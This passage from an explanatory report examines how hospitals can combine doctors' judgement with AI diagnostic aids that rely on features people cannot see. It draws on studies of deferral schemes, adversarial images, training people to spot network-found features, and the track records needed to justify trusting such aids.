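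In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, so a hospital could decide for each group whether to consult the doctor or follow a risk score.

### Testing whether each party adds anything

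Merging two opinions is worthwhile only if each contains information the other lacks. Comparing their accuracy cannot show whether this is true, because a less accurate doctor may still know something the algorithm does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for such additional information.

One way to test whether a doctor has useful information beyond the algorithm's inputs is to pair patients whose inputs to the algorithm are identical, then randomly swap the doctor's decisions within some of the pairs. If the doctor has no such information, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. Researchers repeat the swapping many times and count how often the swapped decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones. If this almost never happens, the doctor probably has extra information.

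They tried the test on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse, to help decide whom to admit. Doctors' own decisions were right for only 55% of patients, because they admitted many who turned out not to need hospital care. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%, though it would have missed far more patients who needed care.

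The researchers then examined 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed hospital care and sent home the one who did not. They had done the reverse in only 2 pairs. In the other 956, swapping the two decisions would not have changed accuracy. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000, so the doctors were using something that the score did not include. They might have asked about blood-thinning drugs, for example.

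The same test with the roles reversed would show whether an aid adds anything to a doctor's judgement. Researchers would pair patients whom the doctor judged alike and swap the aid's outputs. For example, they could pair two scans that a radiologist had called normal, one from a patient who later developed cancer and one from a patient who did not. If REDMOD's errors were independent of the radiologist's, it would flag only the first patient's scan in about 59% of pairs and only the second's in about 5%. If it added nothing to the radiologist's judgement, the two figures would be about equal.

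For this test, the radiologist should rate each scan on a fine scale, because two scans labelled "normal" may not look equally normal. Otherwise, the aid might pass by detecting a faint sign that the radiologist noticed but didn't report. Researchers should also match patients by age and scanner, or the aid might pass by using those differences as a shortcut. A pass would show only that the aid adds information, and the hospital would still need a good way to use it.

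### What these arrangements cost

Doctors who rely on a machine may lose their own skill. The hybrid confirmation tree reduces this risk because people always judge cases without advice. Noti and Chen found signs that constant advice changes people's independent judgements. Their algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and people with selective advice did so in 11.0%. Those without advice were more accurate than usual when they predicted zero.

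Under learned deferral, doctors would get no practice on the cases the machine keeps. The hospital would also stop learning how well doctors judge those cases, so it could not tell whether the machine should start sending them to a doctor.

Responsibility can also become unclear. A person always approves the tree's final answer, but a merging formula can produce a risk estimate that neither the doctor nor the aid gave. Alur and colleagues warn that their method does not resolve questions of accountability. A hospital would have to decide in advance who is responsible if the formula's estimate is wrong.

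When a machine handles a case alone, nobody is there to notice a gross error. An aid could give a confident score to a scan filed under the wrong name, while a radiologist might notice that the patient's records mention an operation that the scan does not show. A hospital could reduce this risk by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the machine handles alone. If 1% of scans had an obvious fault, a sample of 500 would contain at least one faulty scan more than 99% of the time. These readings would also keep radiologists in practice and provide the joint records needed for merging.

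| Arrangement | Conditions that suit it | Main problem with an imperceptible feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | People are skilled, their errors differ, and there are few records for training a model | Two people can outvote a correct aid |
| Learned deferral | Records show who is better at which cases, and feedback is quick | Each decision uses only one party's evidence |
| Role separation by case | AI is reliable on an easily identified group of cases | A radiologist may dismiss an alert on a normal-looking scan |
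| Selective advice | A person must decide, and past cases show when advice helps | People may follow rare advice even when it is wrong |
| Merging formula | Both parties add information, and there are many joint records with known outcomes | Rare diseases provide few cases from which to learn the weights |
| Alert followed by a confirmatory test | A safe, accurate test exists, and its cost is acceptable | The disease may be too early for the test to detect |

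## Can people be taught to perceive the feature, or have it explained?

If a doctor could learn to see the texture behind a REDMOD alert, they could check it as they would a visible lump. The hospital would have less need for special procedures to combine the doctor's judgement with the aid's. Whether doctors can learn this depends partly on whether the feature is beyond human vision or only unfamiliar.

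### Do people respond to patterns they cannot make out?

Some computer-generated images look like static or abstract shapes to people, but neural networks confidently classify them as objects such as guitars or robins. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a network had given to such images. When choosing from 48 labels, about 90% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

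Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this figure is the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, not the share of answers that matched. A participant guessing at random would match the network on about one image in 48, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network. The real participants matched it on only about 10% of the images on average, and none of the 335 matched it on half of them.

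Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano. They offered participants three other labels that fitted the curve equally well: lighter, missile and table lamp. The table compares both teams' results.

| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or one random label (Zhou and Firestone) | 74% | 50% |
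| 48 labels (Zhou and Firestone) | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight labels (Zhou and Firestone) | 29% | 12.5% |
| Network's label and three random labels (Dujmović and colleagues) | 50% | 25% |
| Network's label and three that also fit the image (Dujmović and colleagues) | 28.5% | 25% |
| Choosing one of three new static-like images to fit a label (Dujmović and colleagues) | At chance | 33% |

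People seem to have matched the network mainly by using colours and shapes they could see. When the labels made this strategy useless, most of the agreement disappeared.

A Google DeepMind study comes closer to testing imperceptible features. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes how researchers made two copies of a photograph, for example of a vase. They altered one so that a network would label it a cat, and the other so that the network would label it a truck. Participants were asked which copy looked more like a cat. They typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, yet they picked the "cat" copy reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

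Elsayed and Mozer call the effect subtle. An earlier experiment, which Dujmović and colleagues discuss, also found a small effect. When researchers flashed altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell by less than 10%.

A bias of this kind can be real but too weak to be useful to the person who has it. Suppose people picked the right copy 52% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07. A majority vote among 1,001 people would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but a single, equally sensitive doctor would do hardly better than chance.

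Radiologists may have a stronger sensitivity of this kind. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) reviews experiments in which radiologists saw mammograms for half a second or less and judged whether they were normal. They did better than chance even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They also rated normal-looking mammograms as more abnormal if the woman went on to develop cancer two or three years later. Some experts may therefore already respond to faint, widespread patterns that they can't point to.

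### Learning from right and wrong answers

If experts acquire this sensitivity through experience, novices might acquire it from enough examples. Hegdé (2020) tested this with visible signs of breast cancer in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*. Fourteen people without medical training judged whether mammograms showed cancer and heard a sound when they were right. Nobody told them what to look for. They continued until their d′ reached 1.35, or about 75% correct.

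All fourteen volunteers who finished the training succeeded, after an average of about 1,200 mammograms. Three others left during the training, so the method may be less reliable than it appears. A second group needed only about 700 mammograms. They could look at each one again after answering, with the suspicious area outlined, but they also had a sharper screen, which may explain some of the difference.

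Raat and colleagues set a harder task because many of their mammograms contained no visible lesion. Some showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in her other breast, and others came from women whose cancer became visible one to six years later. Fifteen novices completed nine training sessions of 720 mammograms each, and learned after every answer whether the mammogram was normal or abnormal. The researchers tested them before training, after training, and again seven to ten days later.

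Participants' average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, then fell to 0.26 at the last test. With a neutral threshold, the rise is equivalent to being right 57% of the time instead of 55%. The change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.077). Nine participants who had improved during training showed a clear gain straight afterwards, including on mammograms without a visible lesion, but lost most of it within ten days.

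People therefore gained very little lasting skill from more than 6,000 examples. Raat and colleagues suggest that this skill needs constant practice. They cite evidence that radiologists who read more mammograms each year form better first impressions, regardless of their years of experience. A hospital would find it hard to provide this practice for pancreatic scans because feedback is so slow.

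### Learning from a description

Telling people what to look for may work better. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to teach people to recognise a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which neural networks can do but ophthalmologists could not. They trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with such photographs. In each test, participants saw a man's retina next to a woman's and had to choose the man's.

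Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than guessing. Both groups then watched a presentation about differences the researchers had found with a neural network's help, such as a darker area around the optic disc in men, and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. The training took about 15 minutes in total. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

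These scores can be compared with a network's AUC, which is the probability that it chooses correctly from such a pair. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, while Poplin and colleagues' network, trained on far more data, reached 0.97. The lesson raised people's accuracy about a third of the way from chance to the level of the best network.

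Participants scored higher during practice (74% for the ophthalmologists, 80% for the others) than in the test that followed. The practice pairs may have been easier, or the feedback may have helped only temporarily. The researchers tested participants only once after the lesson, so it is not known how much they would have remembered a week later.

The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long practice. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, novices soon did as well as professionals. The hard part of such tasks may be finding the feature, rather than learning to see it once someone has explained it.

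A model can also help to prepare the lessons. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a method that starts with pictures the model predicts will be easy for people, and alters them to make each category more distinct. As training continues, the pictures become harder and the alterations weaker. People who trained this way classified new, unaltered pictures more accurately and finished training sooner. However, the method depends on a network trained to resist small changes to a picture, so it probably teaches robust features and leaves out the faint ones that only machines detect.

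### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people chess ideas that human teachers didn't have. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that represented strategic ideas, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

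Four leading grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and solved new ones. All four improved, although nobody had named the ideas or explained them in words. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from learning the ideas and how much from practice with unusual positions.

Chess also differs from reading a CT scan because a grandmaster can see every piece on the board, so AlphaZero's advantage lies in evaluating the position better. The grandmaster can test a surprising move by working out the likely replies. A radiologist has no comparable way to test a surprising alert, because part of the evidence is invisible and the outcome is months or years away.

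### Explanations that the user can check

When people cannot learn to see a feature, the aid might still explain each piece of advice. The most common way to explain advice about an image is a heat map, but as in the retinal studies, the map shows where the network found something but not what it found.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the aid's answer. Suppose an aid reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. The user can trace the route much more easily than solve the maze, and will notice if it goes through a wall. Fok and Weld think this is why explanations have rarely helped people and machines do better together than either does alone. Most explanations describe how the machine reached its answer, which does not let the user check whether the answer is right.

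Advice is even harder to verify when the user cannot perceive the feature behind it. If an AI aid highlights one end of a pancreas that looks normal, the radiologist sees nothing there to check. If the aid also reports that a texture count is unusually high, the radiologist can have a second computer repeat the count. A matching result confirms that the pattern is present, but not that it means cancer.

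A heat map can still expose some mistakes. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends using heat maps to check that a network attends to plausible structures, such as blood vessels, rather than artefacts. If the map highlights the letters at the edge of an X-ray, the doctor has good reason to ignore the score. But a map that highlights the right organ is only weak evidence that the aid is reliable, because the network may be using a shortcut inside the organ.

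A biological explanation could give what the heat map lacks, a reason why the texture should change in an early tumour. A good explanation may make it more likely that a pattern is real, but researchers still need to compare the aid's predictions with what happens to patients, because plausible explanations have often misled doctors. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected these drugs to save lives after a heart attack, but they increased deaths from irregular heartbeats.

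### Making the feature visible by exaggerating it

Unlike a heat map, some explanations change the picture to show what would raise or lower the network's score. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) used a simple version to teach people to distinguish similar birds. Learners saw two photographs with a region highlighted in each, and were told that if the first region looked like the second, the first bird would look more like a red-faced cormorant. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) tested a later version on 25 people, who learned more when the two regions showed the same part of the bird.

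Newer methods generate a new picture. Changing pixels just to raise a network's score would only produce an adversarial example, so researchers use a generator, a second model trained to produce realistic images, and search for realistic changes that alter the score.

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, a method that uses an image generator with many internal settings, each of which changes some aspect of the picture. StylEx adjusts the settings one at a time to find those that most affect a classifier's output, then shows the user the same picture with each of these settings turned up and down. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, one setting might change the shape of the pupils and another might open the mouth.

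In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used a similar approach to study judges. They trained a network to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. They then generated pairs of faces, one altered to raise the predicted chance of jail and the other to lower it, and asked participants to describe the difference. Many said that one face looked better groomed. In a second round, participants noticed that one face was fuller or heavier.

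Such descriptions might apply only to the generated faces, so Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people rate real mug shots for these qualities. Judges were less likely to jail defendants whom the raters considered well groomed or full-faced. People could therefore recognise these predictive features in unaltered photographs, but nobody had thought to look for them before.

Delavari and colleagues found the retinal differences for their 15-minute lesson in much the same way, and their checks show that exaggerated pictures can mislead. When they altered retinal photographs so that their network rated them as more male, thick, vessel-like tubes appeared and the optic disc became more prominent. They turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses about measurable differences. A set of 100 new photographs supported nine of them, but only five of those nine held up in another 400.

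The hypotheses that failed included all three about the size, brightness and sharpness of the optic disc. In the first set, men's discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations, a substantial difference. In the second, the difference was only 0.12 and could have been due to chance. If the researchers had stopped after the first set, they would have taught doctors to rely on a difference that may not exist.

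Even the five confirmed differences were small. Men's retinas had more points where blood vessels branch, but only by 0.30 standard deviations. Someone who counted these points perfectly would correctly choose the man's retina from a pair about 58% of the time. If all five differences were independent, using them together would give a score of about 65%. Three of them are measures of the same network of vessels, so the true limit is probably lower. But participants scored 66%, so they may also have learned something from the practice pairs, beyond the differences the researchers had described.

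Known clinical measurements can capture more of the information. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults from a combination that included colour, the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, which is still well below the best networks. Delavari and colleagues also warn that the researchers tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without allowing for chance findings.

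Another weakness of their own study was that the photographs came without information about ethnicity. If more of the men than the women belonged to a group with darker retinas, this could partly explain the darker area around the optic disc. Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* describes the team's later work on people with diabetic eye disease, in which they matched men and women for ethnicity, age, blood sugar and disease severity before training a network to recognise sex.

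### The better feature or the familiar one

An aid could also convert an imperceptible feature into a number and let the doctor learn from experience what it means. At first, though, the doctor may do better with a less informative sign that they already understand. Similarly, many weather apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*).

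In the model that Noti and colleagues propose, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent features. Each feature has a correct weight, a, and the person believes that the weight is h. An algorithm decides which features to show, and the person makes the prediction. When every feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the person's average squared error is

error = sum of (a − h)² for the features shown + sum of a² for the features withheld

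Showing a feature helps only if the person's mistake about its weight is smaller than the weight itself. In an example from Noti and colleagues, a doctor can use three tests with correct weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, and so overrates the most informative test by 0.5, which is more than its correct weight.

| Tests shown to the doctor | Average squared error |
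|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| Test 1 only | 0.30 |
| Test 2 only | 0.10 |
| Tests 2 and 3 | 0.0925 |
| All three | 0.2525 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should withhold test 1, the best test. But suppose the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once. Showing all three tests then produces an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Showing only tests 2 and 3 produces an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns the weight of test 1. With at least three patients, showing all three tests produces a lower total error.

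The choice also depends on how much the algorithm's designers care about later patients. In this example, teaching the doctor about test 1 is worthwhile only if each patient counts more than 64% as much as the one before. Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm never needs to change which features it shows as the person learns, so if a feature is worth teaching, the algorithm should show it from the start.

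According to the formula, showing a doctor the value of a feature they have never heard of does harm only if they give it more than twice the correct weight. Their initial weight for it is zero, so ignoring the number changes nothing, and giving it too little weight is better than ignoring it. But this result depends on the features being independent. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did worse partly because they counted overlapping evidence twice, which cannot happen in this model.

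The model also assumes that people eventually learn the correct weights, which could take a long time for a rare disease. Among patients with a 1% starting risk, about one REDMOD alert in 27 would be right. A doctor who followed 27 patients with alerts for years would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no cancer, and might conclude that the alerts were worthless. Doctors would learn the correct weight much sooner from the combined records of many hospitals than from their own patients.

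### Which features people can learn to use

People are most likely to learn a feature if someone can describe it and it is large enough to see in a single image. A well-groomed face meets both conditions, and a retina with more branching vessels meets them to a lesser extent. Such features seemed imperceptible, or at least went unnoticed, because nobody had identified them. Once people learn one, they can use it without the machine and notice when it is absent.

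Other features, like the texture measures in REDMOD, are too faint to see but have a clear definition. A computer can display them as a number or colour the scan to show where they are strongest, much as a thermometer shows a temperature difference too small for a doctor to feel. Two hospitals can check that they get the same reading from the same scan. But nobody can learn what the reading means for a patient's risk by looking at the display.

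Information spread over many weak patterns is the hardest to turn into something a person can perceive. A person who learned to recognise one of the 101 faint patterns in the earlier example would still be right only 55% of the time, and nobody could count all 101 by eye. This may be why five confirmed retinal differences explain so little of what the best networks can do.

Automated searches for new markers have so far worked best on features that people can already see. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, reviewed methods that look for unusual patterns in retinal images without being told which signs to find. These methods can rediscover signs that specialists already use, but they work best on strong contrasts and well-defined structures, and still have difficulty with less distinct abnormalities.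 Wittmann and colleagues see the discovery of new signs mainly as a hope for the future. For now, a doctor who uses the faintest features has to accept their meaning without being able to check it.

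## What track record would justify relying on the aid?

A doctor who cannot check what an aid's output means for a patient can still look at the aid's track record, meaning how its past outputs compare with independently established outcomes. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify believing the aid without understanding how it works. If it can, a hospital still has to decide what to count and how many cases are enough.

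### Justified belief without insight

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone who reads a good thermometer is justified in believing the result, even if they don't know how it works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this view to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed reliabilism in 1979. One good cup of espresso may be luck, but if it came from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too. In a later chapter, Durán extends the account to a broader range of algorithms.

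In its original form, reliabilism doesn't require people to know that the process behind their beliefs is reliable. Suppose two hospitals buy the same accurate aid, one after studying its test results and the other after seeing an advertisement. On this view, doctors at both hospitals are justified in believing its outputs. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists who rely on a method should also be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They accept reasons such as tests against real outcomes, agreement between differently built models, and a history of successes and failures. They also accept expert judgement, but consider it weak on its own. It is weaker still when the expert cannot perceive the feature.

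The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medical AI in 2019. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, sets out his argument. It starts from the fact that doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. If careful trials can justify prescribing lithium, comparable evidence should justify using an aid that nobody understands.

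Medicine's experience with explanations supports London. Plausible explanations misled doctors about the heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths and about beta-carotene. Many researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene to prevent lung cancer, but in a large trial, high-risk people who took it with a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than the comparison group.

### Does the record apply to the next patient?

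Critics reply that a track record justifies reliance only in cases like those it contains. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. The software had always worked on Ariane 4, but those flights had never tested it at a horizontal velocity as high as Ariane 5's. Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its horizontal velocity had exceeded the largest number that part of the software could store.

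The Ariane engineers could have found this problem in advance, since they could read the code and calculate the new rocket's speed. A hospital may not know which changes affect an aid that uses an imperceptible feature. Doctors usually judge whether a new case resembles earlier ones by looking at it, but two scans that look the same to a radiologist may differ in the texture the aid measures. Goodman's riddle about "grue" also shows that past cases alone cannot establish which resemblances will continue to matter.

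The comparison with drugs also partly supports the critics. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a drug trial shows only that a molecule works at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, for certain patients. Doctors need this information to judge whether the drug will help someone outside the trial. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers of medical AI to provide the equivalent, including who should use the system, what equipment it needs and how its input data were collected and processed.

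Evidence that an aid works at one hospital may apply less well elsewhere than evidence from a drug trial would. A pill contains the same molecule at every hospital, but a scan of the same patient can differ from one scanner to another.

Reliabilists have a good answer to the problem of judging likeness. If the record comes from a random sample of the patients for whom a hospital will use the aid, nobody has to decide which resemblances matter. The sampled patients differ from the others only by chance, even in features nobody has identified. If an aid is right about 930 of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, its accuracy across the whole group they were drawn from is probably between 91% and 95%, whatever features the aid uses. This answer does not cover next year's patients or those at another hospital.

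Even a representative sample may hide differences between patients. If an aid is right on 95% of scans from a new scanner and 55% of those from an old one, and 95% of scans come from the new one, its overall accuracy is 93%. A doctor who relied on that figure when reading a scan from the old machine would greatly overestimate the aid's accuracy. Durán quotes another philosopher, Stefan Buijsman, who argues that judging reliability requires a method for choosing the range of cases over which to measure it. A narrower range makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases. A hospital can reasonably measure accuracy separately for each scanner, but if it also divides patients by age, sex, weight and medical history, some groups will be empty.

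### One very serious error

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised another objection, that a single error can be serious enough to undermine an excellent record. Durán illustrates this with a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect, until it places an innocent person at a crime scene. The error barely changes the program's accuracy, but on Humphreys's view it may still be a reason to stop calling the program reliable.

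Durán defends reliabilism by arguing that such errors occur when something that should have supported the program's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In the Ariane case, nobody had adequately checked the old software against the new rocket's flight path. This seems the right way to treat a gross error. If an aid gives a high cancer score to a scan of an empty table, the hospital has learned that the aid does not check whether a patient is present. It should record the false alarm and also find out what else the aid fails to check.

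How much the error matters also depends on what people do with the output, and a record that weighs all errors equally conceals this.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that when the use of a model needs moral justification, reliability is insufficient and the people deploying it must also establish robust human processes. For example, an aid's record might justify believing that a patient has a 20% chance of surviving an operation, but it would not settle whether the hospital may refuse the operation on that basis or how the patient could appeal.

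### Counting disagreements

Advice changes a decision only when the aid and the user disagree, but developers often summarise a record as overall accuracy. The table shows how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs for the earlier example of a user who is right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time, if their errors are conditionally independent.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
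|---|---|---|
| User right | 78.1% | 5.9% |
| User wrong | 14.9% | 1.1% |

The user and the aid disagree in about 21% of cases, and the aid is right in about 72% of those. The other 79% of cases, where they agree, do not help the user decide whether to follow the aid when they disagree.

If the aid wins more than half of the disagreements, a user who always follows it will make fewer errors than one who always ignores it. A hospital can test for this by counting disagreements. It might accept a 5% risk of concluding that the aid is better when it is not, and want an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 72%. The usual approximation for the number of disagreements it needs is

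n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.717 × 0.283)) / (0.717 − 0.5) ]² ≈ 31

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The aid would have to be right in at least 21 of 31 disagreements. Since disagreements occur in about one case in five, collecting 31 takes about 150 cases.

This calculation assumes that the user and the aid judge the same patients. If the hospital tested them on separate groups, it would need about 155 patients in each and still would not know how often the user and the aid disagree. The user must also record a judgement before seeing the aid's output, because the advice may influence any judgement made afterwards.

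The number of cases needed rises quickly as the aid's advantage over the user shrinks. An aid that was right 86% of the time would be right in about 54% of its disagreements with the same user. Showing that it is right in more than half would take about 1,000 disagreements, which would require nearly 4,000 cases.

Even if the aid is right in most disagreements, the user may still have something to contribute. Alur and colleagues found with emergency patients that doctors who are less accurate than an algorithm may still have information that the algorithm lacks. If the track record includes how confident users were, it may show in which disagreements they tend to be right.

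Requiring an aid to be right in more than half of its disagreements with the user makes sense only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. For REDMOD, the important disagreements are alerts on scans that look normal to the radiologist. If 10,000 people each had a 1% risk of cancer, and REDMOD's errors were independent of the radiologist's, there would be about 1,770 such alerts, of which about 45 would be right. REDMOD would be wrong in more than 97% of these disagreements, but following up on the alerts could still be worthwhile if missing a cancer were bad enough.

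In the earlier example, a follow-up was worthwhile above a risk of about 3.2%, and the estimated risk after one of these alerts was 2.5%. To tell reliably whether the true risk is above or below that threshold, researchers would need about 3,600 such alerts, which would mean following roughly 20,000 people until their outcomes were known. A record that shows an aid carries information can therefore still be much too short to show what a doctor should do.

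### Failures that have not happened yet

Even if an aid has never failed badly, a hospital may want to know how often it could. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three": after n cases without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n.

For example, an aid with no serious failures in 300 cases could still fail once in every 100. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases would take 30,000 cases without a failure. Rare, serious errors of the kind that worried Humphreys are therefore hard to rule out by testing. The rule also assumes that the tested cases represent future ones, so 30,000 scans from one machine would provide little evidence about failures that occur only on another.

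When a disease is rare, even a large study may contain few cases. Suppose an aid finds all 20 cancers in a group of 2,000 people. The rule of three puts the highest plausible miss rate at 15%, and an exact calculation gives 14%. The 1,980 people without cancer help measure the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

Researchers would need about 300 true cases to measure a hit rate of about 73% to within five percentage points. At a 1% risk, they would have to follow about 30,000 people to find that many. REDMOD's test included only 63 future cancer patients. Researchers can collect cases faster by searching old records for patients who later fell ill, as REDMOD's developers did, but these patients may differ from those the aid will be used on.

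### Calibration in different groups

An aid can be calibrated overall and still give misleading probabilities for particular groups. Suppose it estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of a disease, and 200 of them turn out to have it. The estimate is correct for the 1,000 as a whole, but they might include 800 patients from one group, of whom 120 (15%) are ill, and 200 from another, of whom 80 (40%) are ill. Doctors who relied on the 20% estimate would underestimate the second group's risk by half.

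A user who could see the feature might notice that it looks different in the second group, but when the feature is imperceptible, only separate records for each group can reveal the problem. These records need many cases. Checking a 20% prediction to within five percentage points requires about 250 patients, so a hospital checking five levels of risk in four groups might need around 5,000. If it can't collect that many, it should at least check the groups where it has reason to expect a difference, such as patients scanned on different equipment.

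### Changes after the hospital starts using the aid

A track record may stop applying because the world changes, which engineers call drift. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a program that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as a cough and loss of smell. If the virus mutates and fewer patients lose their sense of smell, the program will do worse. A doctor who knew the program relied on loss of smell could anticipate the problem. If it relied on a feature the doctor couldn't perceive, the doctor might have no warning until the errors appeared.

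Changes in treatment can also make a record obsolete. One program that predicted pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct in the data, but only because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low scores, their risk would have risen and the program's good record would no longer have applied.

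A hospital can detect some changes quickly by monitoring how often the aid raises an alert, because this doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. If REDMOD's alert rate rose from 19% to 25% of scans, about 280 scans would usually be enough to notice. Noticing a fall in its hit rate from 73% to 60% would take about 77 new cancers. At a 1% cancer risk, the hospital would have to scan about 7,700 people and wait, often for more than a year, for the cancers to appear.

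However, the hospital can't tell from the alert rate alone whether the aid's accuracy has changed. The rate could rise because a new clinic has begun sending sicker patients, or stay steady while the aid flags more healthy people and fewer sick ones. To separate changes in equipment from changes in patients, the hospital could scan the same test object before and after a software update and compare the texture measurements.

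The aid may also change. When a developer retrains it, the old record describes a program the hospital no longer uses. The previous version's results are some evidence about the new one, but they can't replace a new test.

### The precedent of drug-detection dogs

Police officers have relied for decades on dogs that alert when they smell certain drugs. The handler usually cannot smell the drugs, and the dog cannot explain its alert, so American courts have had to decide what track record makes an alert a good enough reason to search a car.

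In 2006 a sheriff's officer in Florida stopped Clayton Harris's truck because of an expired licence plate. The officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. The officer found no drugs that Aldo could detect, but found ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo alerted to the truck again at a later stop, and the search found nothing of interest. Harris argued that Aldo was too unreliable for the dog's first alert to justify a search. The officer had records of Aldo's successful training, but had kept field records only of alerts that led to an arrest.

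Florida's Supreme Court sided with Harris. It reasoned that training and certification had no uniform standard, so a certificate was weak evidence of a dog's reliability. The court required prosecutors to produce several kinds of evidence, including records of how the dog performed in the field and of alerts after which officers found no drugs. Without such records, it said, a judge could not tell whether the dog often made mistakes or responded to its handler's cues.

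The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). It held that judges should consider all the circumstances instead of applying a fixed checklist, and that good performance in controlled training or certification could be enough to trust an alert. The defendant could still challenge the quality of the training or show that something had gone wrong in a particular search. The court accepted that field records might be relevant but doubted they were the best measure of reliability.

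The court reasoned that nobody knows the correct answer for many searches in the field. If a dog fails to alert to a car containing drugs, the officer usually lets the car go and never learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled traces of drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the trainers know where the drugs are.

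For example, suppose a dog sniffs 1,000 cars, of which 100 contain drugs. It alerts to 80 of these and to 90 of the others. Officers search only the 170 cars with alerts and find drugs in 80. Their records will show 90 apparent false alarms, though some may be responses to old traces. The records will show no misses, even though the dog missed 20 cars with drugs.

Hospital records can have the same gaps. Doctors may not test patients without an alert, so they don't find out about some of the tumours the aid misses. A correct alert may also look false because the tumour is still too small to show on a follow-up scan. But hospitals have better ways to fill these gaps than the police do. They can follow all their patients through a cancer registry or offer a test to a random sample of those without alerts, whereas officers cannot search cars at random to find out what a dog missed.

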